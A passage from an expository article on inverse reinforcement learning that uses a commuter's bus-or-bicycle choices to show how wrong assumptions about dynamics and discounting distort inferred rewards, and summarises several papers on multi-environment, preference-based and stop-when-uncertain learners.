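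*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) determines V by convention, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Economists' practice of giving a reference action zero reward is a special case. Under the reference-action convention, V can't exceed α/(1 − γ) times the largest value of −log π for that action, so the residual stays in proportion to the mistake. The paper's theorem bounds the reward error by the sum of the estimation errors in the Q-function and the policy. It multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ) and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the states the chosen policy would visit.

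But the convention itself may be false. If the learner sets the rewards for cycling and for carrying on at work to zero, it infers a reward of 0.2 for the bus, whatever punctuality it assumes. These rewards rank the bus and the bicycle correctly, but they imply that the commuter doesn't care about being late. The learner therefore predicts that the commuter will still take the bus on 55 per cent of mornings even if the service gets worse.

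Rewards that depend only on the state let the data determine V. The reward is then the same for every action in a state, so subtracting the inversion formula for one action from the formula for another gives

α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E_a[V(s′)] − E_b[V(s′)]),

where E_a and E_b are expectations over the outcomes of actions a and b. Observed choices now reveal differences in value, provided the actions lead to sufficiently different places. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to identify the reward.

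How much a mistake matters depends on how different the actions are. Suppose two bus lines are equally comfortable, line A is punctual 81 per cent of the time and line B 80 per cent, and arriving early is worth 10 more than arriving late. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the log odds of choosing line A are 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. The learner divides 0.09 by 0.9 times the difference in punctuality that it assumes:

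| Assumed punctuality of A and B | Inferred value of arriving early |
|---|---|
| 81 and 80 per cent | 10 |
| 82 and 80 per cent | 5 |
| 80.5 and 80 per cent | 20 |
| 80 and 81 per cent | −10 |

If the choice were between this 80 per cent bus and a bicycle that is always on time, an error of one percentage point in the bus's assumed reliability would change the inferred value only from 10 to about 9.5 or 10.5. Mathematicians call equations like those for the two bus lines ill-conditioned, because a small change in the coefficients causes a large change in the solution.

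Mistakes about the discount factor are less of a problem for state-only rewards. If the choices determine V up to a constant, a learner with the wrong γ infers values that are too large or too small by the factor γ_true/γ_assumed. Putting these into the inversion formula gives

R_inferred(s) = R_true(s) + (γ_true/γ_assumed − 1) V_true(s) + a constant.

With a discount factor of 0.90 in place of 0.91, the error in each state's reward is about 1.1 per cent of that state's value. The error here is proportional to the mistake in the discount factor, unlike in Theorem 4, which allows every reward function.

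If the dynamics are wrong, there may be no state-only reward that fits. Suppose the commuter also has a taxi that is early 90 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes 85 per cent. The value of arriving early is then 10 if the learner compares the bicycle with the bus, and 20 if it compares the taxi with the bus. A learner that looks for the best fit will choose a value in between. The residual formula no longer holds exactly, because it assumes a perfect fit, but the poor fit is evidence that one of the learner's assumptions is wrong. A learner that allows any reward never gets this evidence, because it can always fit the behaviour perfectly.

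The true reward may not depend on the state alone, though. Our original commuter finds cycling tiring and takes the bus on 55 per cent of mornings. A learner that ignores this effort accounts for the preference for the less punctual bus by inferring that arriving early is worth −1.1.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

A learner can allow rewards for actions and still determine V if it watches the same demonstrator under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough when the learner knows both exactly. The roadworks example in the section on discounting covers the case where the learner doesn't know both exactly.

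On normal mornings the bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time and the commuter's log odds of taking it are 0.2. During roadworks the bus is punctual 30 per cent of the time and the log odds fall to −4.3. The drop of 4.5 equals 0.9 times the drop in punctuality times the value of arriving early, so a learner with the right figures infers a value of 10. If it believes the bus is normally punctual 90 per cent of the time, it infers 8.3. With data from normal mornings alone, it could have inferred any value.

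If the roadworks instead reduce punctuality only from 80 to 78 per cent, the log odds fall by 0.18. A learner that believes the second figure is 79 infers a value of 20, and one that believes it is 81 infers −20. For the inferred value to be accurate, the environments must differ by much more than the learner's mistakes about them. In 2022 Paul Rolland and colleagues turned Cao and colleagues' requirement into a condition on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities, and extended it to cases where the learner knows these probabilities only approximately. Rank counts the independent equations but doesn't measure how close they are to being dependent, which is why the errors are so large in the example with 78 per cent.

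Observing more environments doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake. Suppose the learner overestimates the bus's punctuality by ten percentage points in every environment. A reward of −1.9 for the bus and a value of 10 for arriving early will then fit the commuter's choices perfectly, however many environments the learner observes. The value of arriving early is right, but the learner has again mistaken the buses' unpunctuality for the commuter's dislike of buses. If the learner's mistakes vary from one environment to another, a third environment will usually reveal them, because no single reward will fit all three.

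In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Victor Villin and colleagues studied how a learner should choose the environments in which it watches a demonstrator. Their learner first cycles through a fixed set of environments, then picks the one where it would learn most about the parts of the reward it is least sure of. It judges this by how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to a change in the reward.

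Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial cycle, the worst loss across the set of environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. A new environment adds a loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the original environments reveals. The bound on this added loss grows with the square of the largest allowed size of the reward's parameters and with the square of the sine of an angle that measures how much the new environment depends on those unseen parts. Once again, the error depends on the size of the rewards multiplied by a mismatch between environments.

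In one test on random processes with 20 states and five actions, the learner could choose among ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured its worst loss in 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| choosing actively from the start | 0.126 |
| cycling first, then choosing actively | 0.136 |
| always cycling | 0.196 |
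| one fixed environment | 0.244 |

In a maze task, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In such a maze an MCE demonstrator wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the squares within reach are equally good.

These guarantees require the true dynamics, because the algorithm uses each environment's transition probabilities to compute the best policies and to judge how informative the environment is. An appendix covers misspecified experts, but only those whose behaviour in all the environments fits a single reward close to the true one. Villin and colleagues give the examples of people who are slightly mistaken about the task's aim or who act more randomly than the learner assumes. With such experts, the learned reward does about as well as the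 demonstrator, and more demonstrations can't remove the remaining loss.

The residual formula shows which false beliefs the appendix could cover. When rewards depend only on state and action, a demonstrator with false beliefs acts like a well-informed one whose reward for each action has shifted by γ(E_believed − E_true)[V(s′)]. A commuter who always underestimates the bus's punctuality by ten percentage points acts as if every bus ride were worth 0.9 less, in every environment. The appendix could cover this error if it is mild enough. It would not apply if the commuter misjudged the bus only during roadworks, because the reward would then shift in one environment but not in the others.

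### Asking for comparisons, or not inferring a reward

If people compare recorded episodes, the learner no longer has to work out what they expected to happen. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies such comparisons when part of the state is hidden, such as a chatbot user's intent. The learner estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model of the dynamics, then infers the reward from the comparisons. The bound on the reward error has separate terms for the limited number of comparisons, the error in the model, and a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons reduce the first term but not the second.

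The error in the estimated hidden state is at most proportional to the error in the model's parameters, provided that old errors fade quickly enough. Zolnouri and Cayci express this as

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Each equals 1 when the overlap is complete. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, the left side is 0.5, and errors accumulate to at most twice the bound for a single step. If κ_P is also 0.5, the left side is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. The condition is demanding because in many environments the next state depends heavily on the current one.

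A learner that only has to copy behaviour needs neither the reward nor a model of the dynamics. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a learner that has watched an expert in one environment and must act in another, where the dynamics may be completely different. It has the expert's states and actions from the first environment but only the states from the second, as in dashcam footage that doesn't show how the driver moved the wheel.

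The learner picks one policy that agrees with all the recorded actions, and a small group of others that agree with them too. It follows the first policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the original environment, and that in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. With n recordings from each environment, the bounds on the chance of stopping and on the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost) both shrink roughly as 1/√n.

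This avoids mistakes about the dynamics because it uses recordings of the expert in the new environment instead of a model. Those recordings must already exist, and the main results assume that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. The guarantee for the new environment also doesn't cover what happens after the learner stops, so a car that pulled over immediately in its first snowstorm would satisfy it.
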